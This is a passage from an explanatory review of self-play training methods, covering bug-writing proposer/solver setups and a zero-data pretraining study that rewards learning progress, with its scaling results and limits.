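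Even with access to real code, the proposer's tasks varied little when the prompt simply asked for bugs. It mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less. Telling the proposer to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing these removals with bugs that undid past changes to the project worked best. People therefore still helped make the tasks useful, through the instructions they wrote and their past changes to the code.

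Wei and colleagues also trained a model only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play runs. It did worse than the model that kept writing new bugs. This supports letting the tasks change as the solver changes, although writing bugs may also be useful practice.

### Learning from programs alone

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead removed human data from training altogether. They started with two small neural networks with random weights. The *generator* writes programs in a very simple programming language, and each program outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The *learner* learns to predict the next byte. The language can express any computable pattern, and every program in it runs without errors.

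Their first idea was to reward the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. But a program can make its output as hard as it likes by adding random bytes, and nobody can learn to predict those. This is the same weakness as rewarding a question because the solver fails at it. They therefore reward *learning progress*:

reward = |⟨g, P·(θ_old − θ_now)⟩|

Here g is the gradient of the learner's prediction error on the new sequence, θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_old is its weights from halfway through the training so far. P rescales each weight the way the learning algorithm does. The angle brackets multiply the two lists of numbers item by item and add up the results.

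Suppose the learner has two weights, and only the first has changed since the halfway point. A sequence earns a reward if training on it would change the first weight again, but not if it would change only the second. A sequence the learner has mastered earns almost nothing because its gradient is near zero. Training on random bytes would change the weights in directions that mostly don't match what the learner has been learning.

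Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and other data that it had never trained on. Its prediction error, or loss, fell with the amount of computation C roughly as

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the level that the loss approaches but doesn't go below. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the gap between the loss and E. Published values of α for models trained directly on text are between 0.048 and 0.099. A model trained by self-play can still predict text less well than these models, because α measures only how quickly the gap shrinks and E can be much higher.

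A learner trained on the generator's programs improved far faster than one trained on random programs in the same language. The generator had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas a search through 164 million random programs found none. Training on artificial grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

Cowsik and colleagues' networks started untrained, and from the rules of a tiny programming language they learned patterns, such as copying and nesting, that help to predict real data. This is good evidence that a model can learn something general from self-written tasks without starting from human data. Wei and colleagues argue that self-play without outside data can't go beyond the rules of its environment and what the model has already learned, but those rules can contain more useful material than this argument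 suggests.

But these patterns can't include facts about the world, like the boiling point of ethanol or how a particular company's software works. Cowsik and colleagues make the same distinction and don't present their method as a replacement for natural data. When they continued training on real data, the self-play model needed less of it than a new model did, for instance 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million. Most of its lead had disappeared by the end of training, and the comparison didn't count the compute used for self-play.

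The result also doesn't show that more computation would fix R-Zero's problems. Cowsik and colleagues' learner always trains on a program's actual output, so it can't learn from a wrong majority answer. The generator's training also works against narrowing by replaying old programs and trying small changes to successful ones, and R-Zero's proposer uses neither method.

Even the steady fall in loss is weaker evidence of continuous progress than it looks. The curve shows the best result from any model size, stage of training or combination of models within each compute budget, so it can't rise even if some runs get worse. A separate test provides better evidence. Cowsik and colleagues trained new, very small learners on programs collected up to different points in the generator's training. Learners with access to later programs did better on text, audio and images, so the generator was still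 finding useful material.

Cowsik and colleagues used no natural data in training, but they chose settings such as the learning rate based on the loss on web text and human DNA. The results on images and music are therefore a cleaner test than the result on text. All their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, compared with 4 billion for the smaller model in the R-Zero experiments. Nobody yet knows whether the trend holds at the larger size.
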